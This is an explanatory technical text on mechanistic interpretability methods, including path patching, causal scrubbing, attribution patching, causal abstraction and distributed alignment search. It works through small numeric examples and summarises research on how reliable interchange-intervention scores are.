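Replacing a component's output affects everything that reads it. *Path patching* restricts the change to chosen routes. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which introduced the IOI task, used it to measure the effect of one attention head (the sender) on a later component (the receiver):

1. Run the base and source inputs and save the output of every attention head.
2. Run the base input again with the sender's output from the source input and every other head frozen at its base value. Let the MLP blocks and normalization layers recompute, and save the value that the receiver would take.
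3. Run the base input once more with nothing frozen, set the receiver to the saved value, and measure the change in the logit difference.

Freezing the other heads blocks every route that passes through them. It also makes step 2 mix values from two inputs into a combination that no single input would produce.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths. Their algorithm copies every part of the network that feeds more than one later part, until each path from input to output has its own copy of the input. For a network with two layers f₀ and f₁, this gives

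output = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

In an ordinary run, all four copies are equal. To test the hypothesis that certain paths don't matter, the researcher feeds the source input to those paths and the base input to the others.

For example, let f₀(x) = 2x and f₁(z) = z², with a base input of 1 and a source input of 2. The ordinary outputs are 12 and 42. Patching the whole of f₀ gives (4 + 1)² + 4 + 1 = 30. Patching only the path through f₀ and then f₁ gives (4 + 1)² + 2 + 1 = 28. The hypothesis that this path is unimportant leaves an effect of 28 − 12 = 16 unexplained, out of a total effect of 42 − 12 = 30. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues average both quantities over many pairs of inputs and report one minus their ratio as the *proportion explained*, which is 47% here.

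Researchers tested a well-known account of induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence, in a two-layer transformer. In this account, a first-layer head marks each token with the token before it, and a second-layer head uses the marks to find what followed the current token earlier in the sequence. These paths explained only 28.2% of the effect, so the account was incomplete even for a very small model. Adding paths in which first-layer heads process the token at their own position raised the figure to 48.6%.

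### Causal scrubbing

Path patching tests where information flows. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* also tests claims about what the information is. It treats a hypothesis as a statement of which internal values a researcher could swap without changing the behaviour, and then makes all of those swaps at once. The algorithm works backwards from the output:

1. Choose a base input.
2. Replace each component that the hypothesis calls irrelevant with its value on a random input.
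3. For each component that supposedly carries some feature, choose a random input with the same value of that feature and take the component's value from there. Apply steps 2 and 3 to the components that feed it.
4. Compute the output, repeat for many base inputs, and compare the performance with that of the original network.

Suppose the inputs to the three-unit network are 1, 2, 5 and 6, and the hypothesis is that only h₃ matters and carries only whether x is greater than 3. For a base input of 1, the algorithm may take h₃ from input 2 and h₁ from input 6, which gives the state (6, 0, 2) and the output 2. The hypothesis passes if the behaviour under study is whether the output exceeds 3, but fails if it is the exact output. The rival hypothesis that only h₁ matters fails in both cases, since taking h₃ from input 5 changes the output to 5.

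A hypothesis can pass the test and still be wrong. Resampling never reveals that h₂ has a weight of 2, because h₂ never varies. If the score is a difference in average loss, errors that lower the loss on some inputs can cancel errors that raise it on others, as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues note about their own method. Testing every path separately is also often impractical in large models, because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

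### How much the results depend on the choice

Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda compared noise with matched words in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. Earlier work with noise had suggested that GPT-2 XL recalls facts mainly in its early-middle MLP layers. Zhang and Nanda found the same peak around layer 16 when they used noise, but the peak was two to five times lower when they swapped the subject for a similar one, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower. On the indirect object identification (IOI) task, the two methods identified different attention heads, and one head that normally helps appeared to hurt performance when they used noise.

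They traced part of the difference to heads that copy a name into the answer. On ordinary prompts, these heads gave 58% of their attention to the correct name. Swapping names preserved this pattern with the roles reversed, but noise split the attention between the two names, 26% to 21%. Restoring a group of earlier heads recovered the full logit difference after a swap but only about half of it after noise. This is fairly direct evidence that noise disrupts the mechanism as well as removing information. However, noise does not always exaggerate peaks, since swapping gave the sharper peak on some arithmetic tasks in another model.

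A *circuit* is a subset of a network's components and connections that supposedly carries out a task. Researchers usually test it by ablating everything else and measuring how much of the original logit difference remains, a score called *faithfulness*. The original IOI circuit scored 87%. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) found that reasonable variations in this test moved the score above 100% or below 0%. Ablating connections instead of whole components raised the score, while replacing states with resampled values instead of averages tended to lower it.

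The result also depended on whether the logit differences were averaged before or after taking the ratio of circuit to full model. If the logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5 for the full model, and 2 and 1 for the circuit, the ratio of the averages is 67%, but the average of the ratios is 125%.

Miller and colleagues' clearest case is a tiny transformer that they knew how to interpret because a compiler had produced its weights from a program. One connection carried only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. The connection doesn't belong in the circuit under resampling, which leaves this information intact, whereas it does under zero ablation, which destroys the information. Three automated search methods had seemed to miss part of the true circuit, but all three recovered it perfectly once Miller and colleagues defined the true circuit with the same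 kind of ablation as the search. They conclude that defining a task requires specifying the ablation as well as the prompts.

Li and Janson's results partly support the view that some ablation methods measure circuit quality better than others. The best circuit they found for IOI had only 29% less loss than the hand-built circuit of the same size when measured with optimal ablation. With the other methods, smaller circuits had 84–85% less loss than the hand-built one. If the hand-built circuit has the right components, optimal ablation measures its quality better. But this argument assumes the hand-built circuit is good, which is one of the things a faithfulness score is supposed to test.

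### Attribution patching

Activation patching needs a separate run for every component, which is expensive in a large model. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed estimating all the effects at once. If the patch moves a component's state from a to a + δ, and M is the output measure, attribution patching replaces the true effect, M(a + δ) − M(a), with the first-order (gradient) approximation from the previous section:

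∇M(a)·δ

Running the network once on each input gives the values of δ, and a single backward pass (a calculation that goes through the network in reverse) gives the gradients for every component. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) applied the same approximation to the connections between components.

The estimate fails when M curves between a and a + δ. *AtP* (2024) identifies saturated attention as one cause. If a head gives nearly all its attention to one token, a tiny change in its query has almost no effect, so the gradient is near zero. Replacing the query could still shift the attention to other tokens. The paper proposes recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the computation after them.

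Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, argue that such local fixes miss most of the error, which comes from curvature in the rest of the network. For MLP neurons, the curvature of the neuron's own activation function had almost no correlation (0.04) with the curvature of the full network. They add the second-order term:

∇M(a)·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

H is the matrix of second derivatives of M. The method never has to compute the whole matrix, because one extra backward pass gives the product Hδ. For large patches, it divides the move into K equal steps and applies the formula at each step, which shrinks the bound on the remaining error by a factor of K².

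For example, suppose M(a) = a³ and the patch moves a from 1 to 5. The true effect is 124, the first-order estimate is 12, and the second-order estimate is 60. Applying the second-order estimate in two steps, from 1 to 3 and then from 3 to 5, gives 18 + 90 = 108, which reduces the error from 64 to 16.

Zhang and Wang measured the average error on the five most important components, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

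| Model and task | First order | Second order | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |

The correction works well on most of the IOI tests, but a single step made the estimates worse on Pythia, and it barely helped with factual recall. To show which components need correcting, Zhang and Wang also offer a reliability score, which is the size of the second-order term divided by the size of the first-order estimate. On Pythia, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the components with a relative error above 50%, but only 36% of the flagged components had such an error.

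On smaller models, the five-step version mostly tied with integrated gradients, an older method that averages the gradient along the path, while using the same amount of compute. Zhang and Wang describe integrated gradients as infeasible for models of 8 billion parameters or more, but by their count the five-step version needs as many backward passes as the ten-point version of integrated gradients they rule out. Only the single-step correction clearly needs less compute. Because the correction aims to match the result of activation patching, even a perfect correction would reproduce any spoofing in the original patch.

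Fast approximations have made it possible to compare circuits across thousands of examples. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, did this for six tasks and five models, taking the top 10% of units as each example's circuit. They measured how much of each circuit consisted of units that appeared in at least half of the circuits for that task. The median was 88.6% when the units were attention heads and MLP blocks, and 3.9% when they were individual neurons.

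The consistent circuits were not specific to their tasks. With integrated gradients scoring, ablating a task's own circuit of heads and blocks reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. Neuron circuits were much more specific. Li and Subramani used zero ablation, but their conclusions also held with mean ablation, so the replacement value probably doesn't explain these results.

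The scoring method made a large difference, however. For the same task, integrated gradients and another method, relevance patching, gave circuits of heads and blocks with an overlap of 0.23 (units in both circuits divided by units in either). Circuits that integrated gradients gave for two different tasks had a higher overlap, 0.56.

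## Testing whether a network carries out a given algorithm

A circuit shows which parts of a network matter for a task, but not what those parts compute. Suppose someone claims that a network adds three numbers by adding two of them and then adding the third. A researcher can test this by writing the algorithm as a small causal model, intervening on one of its variables, making the matching intervention on the network, and comparing the two outputs. The theory behind this comparison is called *causal abstraction*.

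### Adding three numbers in two steps

Here are two algorithms for adding the digits p, q and r:

S = p + q,  y = S + r
T = q + r,  y = p + T

Suppose one algorithm adds three numbers by computing S, the sum of the first two, and then adding the third. Another computes T, the sum of the last two, and then adds the first. Both give the same answer on every input, so ordinary testing can't show which one a network uses. But their answers can differ if we intervene by replacing S or T with its value from another input. Take the base input (1, 2, 3) and the source input (4, 5, 7). If we run the first algorithm on the base but copy S from the source, it gives 9 + 3 = 12. If we run the second on the base but copy T from the source, it gives 1 + 12 = 13.

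Now take a network with two neurons:

h₁ = 0.6(p + q) − 0.8r,  h₂ = 0.8(p + q) + 0.6r,  y = −0.2h₁ + 1.4h₂

This network also adds correctly. Its state is (−0.6, 4.2) on the base, which gives 6, and (−0.2, 11.4) on the source, which gives 16. Neither neuron holds p + q by itself, so it isn't obvious what to copy to test the first algorithm. The table compares four choices, first on this pair of inputs and then on all one million pairs of digit triples.

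| Part of the state copied from the source | Output on this pair (prediction: 12) | Share of all pairs that match the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 5.92 | 1.1% |
| h₂ | 16.08 | 1.4% |
| Whole state | 16 | 10% |
| Projection on (0.6, 0.8) | 12 | 100% |

The last column is the *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA), the share of patched runs whose output matches the high-level model's prediction. The direction (0.6, 0.8) scores 100% because the projection of the state on it equals p + q. Patching along it moves the base state to (3, 9), which changes p + q from 3 to 9 and leaves r at 3. Copying the whole state also copies r, so the output matches the prediction only when the two inputs have the same r.

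The second algorithm can't reach 100% at this layer, whatever we copy. The inputs (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) produce the same state, so any given patch leads to the same output for both. But with T copied from the source, the algorithm predicts 13 for one and 14 for the other.

IIA also detects the unused neuron A = p + q in the earlier toy network. Copying A between inputs does not change the network's output, so the output matches the first algorithm's only when the two inputs already have the same p + q, which gives an IIA of 6.7%.

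### The definition

In general, we have a low-level model L (the network), a high-level model H (the algorithm) and two maps. The map τ translates a complete setting of L's variables into a complete setting of H's. The map ω translates interventions on L into interventions on H. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, call H an *exact transformation* of L under τ and ω if, for every intervention i that ω translates,

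τ(Solve(Lᵢ)) = Solve(H_ω(i))

Here Lᵢ is the network after intervention i, and Solve gives the resulting values of all its variables. Choosing an input also counts as an intervention. The equation holds when intervening on the network and translating the result gives the same values as translating the intervention and applying it to the algorithm. In the example, both give p = 1, q = 2, r = 3, S = 9 and y = 12.

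Both maps may be undefined for some inputs, but every setting of H must be an output of τ, and every intervention on H under consideration must be an output of ω. The map ω must also preserve order, so if one intervention sets everything another does and more, the same must hold for their translations.

Rubenstein and colleagues introduced exact transformations in 2017. Their definition allows τ to mix low-level variables in almost any way. In 2019, Beckers and Halpern defined *constructive abstraction*, which also requires the maps to come from an *alignment*. An alignment gives each high-level variable its own group of low-level variables, with no overlap between groups, and a function that computes the high-level variable's value from the group's values. It ignores low-level variables that belong to no group.

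*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) illustrates this with a vote, an example that goes back to Rubenstein and colleagues. The low-level model has 99 voters and a vote total. The high-level model has the number of yes votes in each of three groups of 33 voters, and whether the petition passes, which requires more than 49 yes votes. Many different interventions on the first group's votes produce exactly 20 yes votes, and all of them translate to the same high-level intervention, which sets that group's count to 20. The abstraction holds because they all have the same effect on the result. If one member of the group could persuade people in the other groups, the result could depend on whether that member was among the 20, and the abstraction would fail.

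In the addition network, the groups consist of directions rather than neurons. *Causal Abstraction* handles this case by rewriting the network in new coordinates. Here, these are the projection on (0.6, 0.8), which equals p + q, and the projection on (−0.8, 0.6), which equals r. The rewriting is reversible, so it loses no information, and the ordinary definition then applies to the new coordinates.

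Trained networks rarely satisfy the equation perfectly. *Approximate* abstraction replaces it with a score that depends on how we measure the similarity of two high-level settings, how probable each intervention is, and how we summarize the results. One such score, IIA, counts a similarity of 1 if the outputs match and 0 if they don't, and averages over interchange interventions. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern instead proposed using the largest error over all interventions. The two can disagree sharply, since an algorithm with an IIA of 95% may be completely wrong on the remaining 5%. Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026) point out in *PLOT* that a high IIA on the tested pairs does not by itself establish an exact or constructive abstraction.

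### Why the copied values come from real inputs

An alignment needs a function that maps states of the network to values of the algorithm's variables, such as "S = 9". Nobody knows this function in advance, so Geiger and colleagues construct it from inputs. If an input produces a vector at the site, they run the algorithm on the same input and assign the resulting value of S to that vector. A vector that no input produces gets no value. A researcher can still insert one, but the algorithm then makes no prediction to compare with the network's output. Interchange interventions avoid this problem because every copied vector comes from a run on a known input.

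The construction fails if two inputs produce the same vector but different values of the high-level variable. In that case the proposed alignment is wrong. For instance, nothing at the hidden layer of the addition network can represent p alone, because swapping p and q leaves the state unchanged.

When a task has few enough inputs, researchers can check every case. *Causal Abstraction* uses a task called hierarchical equality, in which the input is two pairs of objects and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The natural algorithm computes whether the first pair matches, whether the second does, and whether those two answers agree. With three possible shapes, there are 81 inputs, 6,561 combinations of a base and a source, and 531,441 combinations of a base and two sources, with one source for each intermediate answer. A small network with hand-chosen weights passed the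 test on all of them.

Lorenz and Tull treat interventions of this type separately in their theory. They describe a causal model by the *queries* it can answer. A do-query takes the new value of a variable as an input, and any value is allowed. An *interchange query* takes only inputs to the model: one for the base, and one for the source of each group of variables to be replaced. The model computes the replacement values from the sources, so an interchange query cannot set a variable to a value that never arises in the model.

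Lorenz and Tull call the relation between the two models an *interchange abstraction* if they agree on all interchange queries. They show that it amounts to constructive abstraction restricted to replacement values that inputs produce. This is a weaker claim because it doesn't establish how the network responds to other values, but the restriction matters little for explaining ordinary behaviour.

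However, copying values from real runs does not guarantee that the patched state is natural, because the combination may not occur in any real run. In the addition example, the patched state (3, 9) combines r = 3 from the base with p + q = 9 from the source. If the inputs can be any three digits, (4, 5, 3) produces this state. But if the network only ever receives digits in ascending order, as in both example inputs, p + q is never more than 2r, so no input combines a sum of 9 with an r of 3.

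The example network still gives 12. A different network might have another neuron that adds max(0, p + q − 2r) to the output. This term is zero for every ascending triple, so the network would still add those correctly, but the patched run would give 15, which would count as evidence that the network doesn't carry out the algorithm. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) is about patched states that differ from natural ones in this way.

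### Patching, mediation, scrubbing and erasure as abstraction

*Causal Abstraction* also restates most of the methods from earlier sections in these terms. The methods differ mainly in the high-level model they use.

For mediation analysis, the high-level model is a chain from input to mediator to output. If the mediator carries the whole effect, the indirect effect equals the total effect, and the model needs no direct arrow from input to output.

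Path patching is a *recursive* interchange intervention because the value it copies into the receiver comes from a run that the researcher has already patched. That value may never occur in an unmodified run.

Concept erasure removes information about a concept from a state, for example by deleting the directions that encode it. The high-level model for this test has an input, an output and a switch. When the switch is off, the output matches the network's normal output, and when it is on, the output shows the expected damage, such as bad captions for pictures of dogs after "dog" is erased. No variable in this model stands for the concept itself, so the test can show that the network uses the concept but not how.

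Causal scrubbing has the same form, even though it starts from a detailed hypothesis. It uses the hypothesis only to choose source inputs that agree with the base on some feature, and never intervenes on the hypothesis to obtain a new prediction. To test S = p + q on the base (1, 2, 3), scrubbing could copy the state for S from (3, 0, 8), where the sum is also 3, and check that the output stays at 6. An interchange intervention could copy it from (4, 5, 7) and check that the output changes to 12. Scrubbing therefore tests which differences between inputs leave the output unchanged, while interchange interventions test whether the other differences change it correctly.

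This common language makes the methods easier to compare, but an explanation can fit into it without describing the algorithm. In the erasure model, for example, the output with the switch off is defined as whatever the network outputs. An abstraction describes the algorithm only if the high-level model specifies the steps between input and output.

### Distributed alignment search

In the addition example, the right direction followed from the weights. In a trained network, researchers have to look for it. Early studies tried one group of neurons after another, which is slow in large networks and misses variables that are spread over many neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, replaced this search with gradient descent. Their method, *distributed alignment search* (DAS), works as follows:

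1. Choose a site, a high-level model, one of its variables, and a number of dimensions k. The weights of the network stay fixed throughout.
2. Draw many pairs of base and source inputs. For each pair, run the high-level model on the base with the variable set to its source value. The result is the *counterfactual label*.
3. Start from some rotation R, a matrix that rewrites a state in new perpendicular coordinates. Compute R·h_base and R·h_source.
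4. Take the first k coordinates from R·h_source and the rest from R·h_base. Rotate back with R⁻¹, insert the result at the site, and run the remaining layers.
5. Compute the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the counterfactual label. Adjust R to reduce it, and repeat steps 3 to 5 over many pairs.
6. Fix R and measure IIA on new pairs.

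DAS can use the first k coordinates without loss of generality, because a rotation can map any k-dimensional subspace onto them. For the addition network with k = 1, DAS should find a rotation whose first row is (0.6, 0.8) or its negative. To align several variables at once, DAS assigns each variable its own block of coordinates and can copy each block from a different source.

The loss measures only whether the output is right. Some later versions of the method also keep the patched states close to natural ones. Without this constraint, the search can settle on dormant directions, along which natural states hardly vary.

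Step 6 matters because R has almost 17 million adjustable entries when the state has 4,096 numbers. Choosing the layer and k with the best scores is also a form of fitting. Chang and colleagues therefore use three sets of pairs: one to find an alignment, one to make these choices, and one to compute the final score.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues tried DAS on a small network trained on hierarchical equality. When they assigned eight of the first layer's 16 dimensions to each of the two intermediate answers, IIA reached 100%, compared with 60% for a search over groups of neurons. The 100% score comes from the pairs used for fitting. When the high-level variable was instead the identity of the first object, IIA stayed near 50%, roughly chance. The network had apparently computed whether the objects matched and discarded their identities.

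A second experiment tested BERT on the sentence pairs described earlier, which differ in one word. DAS found a subspace for whether one word entails the other, as "dog" entails "mammal", again with an IIA of 100%. But Geiger and colleagues then searched inside it for a smaller subspace that held only the identity of one word, and found one with an IIA of 97–98%. So the original subspace seems to contain the two words rather than their relation. Copying both words also copies their relation, which is why the first score was perfect. In the hierarchical equality network, the same search for a smaller subspace reached an IIA of about 50%.

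DAS has to run separately at every candidate site, which takes a lot of compute. Chang and colleagues narrow down the sites first. For each variable of the algorithm and each candidate site, they record how swapping its value changes the output over many input pairs, then match variables to sites with similar records. Running DAS only at the matched sites gave nearly the same accuracy as running it everywhere. It was about 3.6 times faster on binary addition in a small recurrent network and about 20 times faster on multiple-choice questions in Gemma-2-2B.

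### Learning how many dimensions to copy

In DAS, the researcher has to choose k. For a state of 1,024 numbers, a complete search would need 1,024 runs. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, introduced *Boundless DAS*, which learns the size of each block together with the rotation. Each coordinate gets a weight between 0 and 1 that determines how much of the source value to mix in:

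weight of coordinate k = σ((k − b₁)/β) · σ((b₂ − k)/β)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, b₁ and b₂ are the boundaries of the block, and β sets how blurred they are. With b₁ = 0, b₂ = 3 and β = 1, coordinate 2 has weight 0.64 and coordinate 5 has weight 0.12. With β = 0.1, the weights are almost 1 and 0. Because the boundaries are blurred, gradient descent can move them. Training gradually lowers β, and the final evaluation rounds every weight to 0 or 1, so it uses ordinary patches.

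Wu and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They asked it to say yes only if a price lay between two given amounts, such as $1.30 and $8.55, and compared four algorithms that all solve the task perfectly:

| Intermediate variable | Highest IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Is the price above the lower limit? | 0.85 or more | about 0.50 |
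| Two variables: is it above the lower limit, and is it below the upper one? | 0.85 or more | about 0.50 |
| The midpoint between the limits | about 0.72 | about 0.60 |
| The pair of limits itself | about 0.72 | about 0.60 |

Alpaca answered 85% of the questions correctly. The counterfactual labels come from an algorithm that is always correct, so a score near 0.85 is about as high as one can expect, although a patch occasionally corrects a mistake. The results favour the two algorithms that check the limits but don't distinguish between them, and the second algorithm includes the variable of the first. Raw scores can mislead without a random baseline. For example, a score of 0.72 is only 0.12 above the 0.60 that a random rotation gives.

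### How Llama adds months

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, used DAS to test which of two algorithms Llama-3.1-8B uses to answer questions such as "What month is six months after August?" Earlier work had found that language models represent months and weekdays as points on a circle, so the model might answer by moving around the circle. It might instead compute 8 + 6 = 14 and then convert 14 to February. For steps of up to one full cycle, the model correctly answered 82% of the month questions, 92% of the weekday questions and 97% of the hour-of-day questions.

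They first used DAS to find where the model combines its two arguments. If a patch copies only the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April", the answer should become December. At the last token, just before the MLP block of layer 18, patches of the starting point and of the number of steps both had an IIA above 95%. Just after that block, the IIA for the starting month fell by about 80 points, while patches of the answer reached 100% after layer 18. Ordinary addition prompts such as "6+8=" showed a similar pattern there.

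These scores show where the computation happens but not which algorithm the model uses, since both algorithms combine a month with a number of steps. To tell them apart, Feucht and colleagues patched between tasks. If the model computes an ordinary sum (8 + 6), copying the result from "six months after August" into an addition prompt should give 14. If it moves around the circle, the copied result should not contain the information that the sum was 14 rather than 2.

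The patched model gave the predicted sum in over 60% of cases and never named a month. This figure includes answers that were too high by 100, such as 114 instead of 14, possibly because the month questions never require the model to represent a hundreds digit. Sums of 3 and 15 gave different numbers, although both correspond to March. Even for month questions that the model got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", the patch produced the correct sum in 63% of cases. Patches in the other direction, from addition into questions about months, weekdays or hours, gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time. For months, they did so about as often as the model normally answers correctly.

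The network does represent months on a circle, but the circle appears too late to fit the rival algorithm. At the last token, probes reliably found a circle for the answer only from layers 22–25, several layers after the answer first appeared there. At layer 18, probes trained on addition found circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers rather than months.

Twenty-eight neurons, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP block, do most of the addition. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the other neurons in the block to zero reduced it only to 86%.

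The patches between tasks are the best evidence for ordinary addition, because only they test a prediction on which the two algorithms differ. They also create the least natural states in the study, since each combines part of the state from an arithmetic prompt with the rest of the state from a calendar or clock question. When such a patch fails, the model may not be using the proposed algorithm on that question, the subspace may be missing part of the sum, or the later layers may be unable to process the mixture. Feucht and colleagues studied one model, used only questions that count forward, and did not work out how the later layers turn 14 into February.

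## What a high interchange score proves

An algorithm can correctly predict the output of 95% of patched runs even if the network doesn't run that algorithm. The alignment map may be so flexible that it produces the correct outputs itself, or a different algorithm may score just as well. The failures may all occur on one kind of input, or the sample may be too small to give a reliable estimate.

### A map that fits any algorithm

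DAS rotates a state before swapping some of its coordinates. The definition of causal abstraction also permits any other reversible map φ: apply φ to both states, swap coordinates, apply φ⁻¹ and run the remaining layers. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this freedom makes the test empty. For any algorithm that solves a task and any network that solves it too, some φ gives an IIA of 100%, provided that:

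1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
2. Different inputs produce different states at every layer.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some vector that makes the network choose it without a tie.
4. The network has enough neurons and layers to give each variable of the algorithm its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron per layer to spare.
5. The network answers every input correctly.

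The proof turns φ into a lookup table. If a network adds three digits and has a different state for every triple, φ can be chosen so that each new coordinate identifies the whole input. The input (1, 2, 3) then has the code (123, 123), and (4, 5, 7) has the code (457, 457). Copying the first coordinate from the second input into the first gives (457, 123). No input has this code, so φ⁻¹ can send it to any unused vector. The network appears to compute S = p + q if the later layers turn that vector into 12 (4 + 5 + 3), and T = q + r if they turn it into 13 (1 + 5 + 7).

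There are always enough unused vectors, because the inputs and hybrid codes are countable and the vectors that give 12 are not. The network is continuous, so every vector close enough to one that gives 12 also gives 12. On a real computer, precision is finite, so the argument instead has to assume that there are enough unused vectors. The later layers never add 9 and 3, because whoever built φ has already done so. The construction also sends every hybrid code to a vector that no input produces, so it would fail if patched states had to be natural.

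The two-neuron addition network from the previous section doesn't meet the second condition, which is why no map could make the T algorithm fit it. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost surely meet this condition, if one ignores rounding, but they assume it for trained networks.

### High scores on untrained networks

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could find it from a limited number of examples. To test whether it can be found, Sutter and colleagues replaced the rotation in DAS with a reversible neural network and trained it in the same way. On the hierarchical equality task, where guessing gives an IIA of about 50%, the most complex maps reached over 80% on a small network with random weights.

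They also tried the indirect object identification task on Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The algorithm's one inner variable recorded whether the two names appeared in the order ABAB or ABBA. Non-linear maps fitted this algorithm almost perfectly to randomly initialised models of every size, although the two smallest models fail at the task even after training. These results go beyond the theorem, which covers only networks that solve the task. Because the untrained networks had learned nothing about names, the maps must have learned the task.

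Even flexible maps did not fit every algorithm. For an algorithm for hierarchical equality that stores the first object's identity, the interchange score stayed near 50% with every type of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their maps, because the states do seem to contain the object's identity.

### Linear maps or any map

Researchers therefore face what Sutter and colleagues call the *non-linear representation dilemma*. If they allow only linear maps, they may miss variables that the network encodes non-linearly, but if they allow any map, even a perfect score is no evidence that the network implements the algorithm.

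Allowing only linear maps may exclude little in practice. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model that encodes a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do so. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as linear. Sutter and colleagues count the circle on which language models place the days of the week as non-linear, whereas *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* counts it as a linear feature with more than one dimension. DAS can copy the plane that contains such a circle, so a linear map can capture it.

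Another reply is to limit the map's complexity in some other way. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), for example, uses linear maps that can't lengthen any vector. The same problem arose earlier with probes, since a powerful probe can learn a task by itself. Researchers proposed checking how well a probe memorises arbitrary labels, measuring how many bits it takes to describe, or reporting accuracy at each level of complexity. Sutter and colleagues point out that this debate never produced an agreed rule.

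Comparing scores for maps of different complexity is still more informative than a single score. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the most complex map fitted the algorithm at every stage of training, even long before the model could do the task. The linear map's score rose roughly as the model's accuracy did. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them to favour linear coding, but that they can't justify the intuition formally. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so these maps may also have learned part of the task.

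Demanding tests of generalisation also help. The non-linear maps did well on new prompts that used familiar names, but IIA was low when the test prompts contained only names absent from training. A random data split would not have revealed this failure. Passing the harder test would be weaker evidence than failing it, because a flexible map could learn either a lookup table or a general rule.

### Random networks as a baseline

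In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "brain activity" that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. They had run many comparisons without correcting for the number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability needs similar checks. It proposes applying the whole method, including any search for a map, to B copies of the network with random weights, and then computing

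p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

If 3 of 100 random networks match the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048.

The paper compares probes on BERT's states with probes on the states of 100 randomised versions of BERT. Probes that predicted whether a film review was positive beat guessing at every layer of BERT, but they were not significantly better than probes on the randomised versions at any layer. Probes that predicted parts of speech were significantly better only at the middle layers. Much of the information about a word's part of speech is already in the vector for its token, and it remains after a pass through random layers.

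The same test applies to IIA. The non-linear maps on Pythia would fail it because they fit untrained models almost perfectly, while the linear maps would probably pass. Fitting a new map to an untrained network tests whether the search could have succeeded without any learned computation. Wu and colleagues used a different baseline with Alpaca, randomly rotating the trained network's states, which tests whether the choice of directions matters. Neither baseline can distinguish between two algorithms that both fit the trained network.

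### Several explanations of one network

Two algorithms can fit the same network even with linear maps. Suppose the state is the three digits, (p, q, r), and the output is their sum. The base is again (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 7). Patching along the direction (1, 1, 0), scaled to length 1, gives the state (4, 5, 3) and the output 12, as the S algorithm predicts. Patching along (0, 1, 1), also scaled to length 1, gives (1, 5.5, 6.5) and the output 13, as the T algorithm predicts. Both algorithms score 100% over all pairs of inputs, even though the network adds all three digits in a single step.

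Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, measured how common such ambiguity is in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They searched for explanations in two ways:

- *Circuit first.* They ran every possible sub-network by itself and kept those that computed XOR perfectly. For each one, they listed every way to label its neurons as logic gates that was consistent with the neurons' values. They found 85 circuits, with an average of 535.8 labellings each.
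- *Algorithm first.* They took two algorithms for XOR and searched for groups of neurons that matched the algorithms' inner variables with an IIA of 100%. They found 159 such alignments after removing redundant ones, and both algorithms had at least one.

When Méloux and colleagues increased each hidden layer from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first method. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one alignment, and none had exactly one labelled circuit.

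XOR is unusually easy to explain in many different ways, though. Apart from the noise added in training, it has only four inputs and therefore 16 combinations of base and source, so an algorithm can pass every test by luck more easily than on a richer task. The number of explanations also fell when networks had to compute several logic functions at once, at least up to four functions. But a larger network can still have many explanations. Méloux and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

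Better interventions can remove some of the ambiguity. In an example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, two units A and B both copy an input X, which is 0 or 1, and the output is A OR B. If we set everything outside a proposed circuit to 0, the circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} all reproduce the output. Preferring the smallest circuit leaves a tie between {A} and {B}. Suppose we instead run the network on X = 0 but replace A's value with its value from a run on X = 1. The output becomes 1, but {B} alone would give 0, which rules out {B}. Patching B in the same way rules out {A}, leaving only {A, B}.

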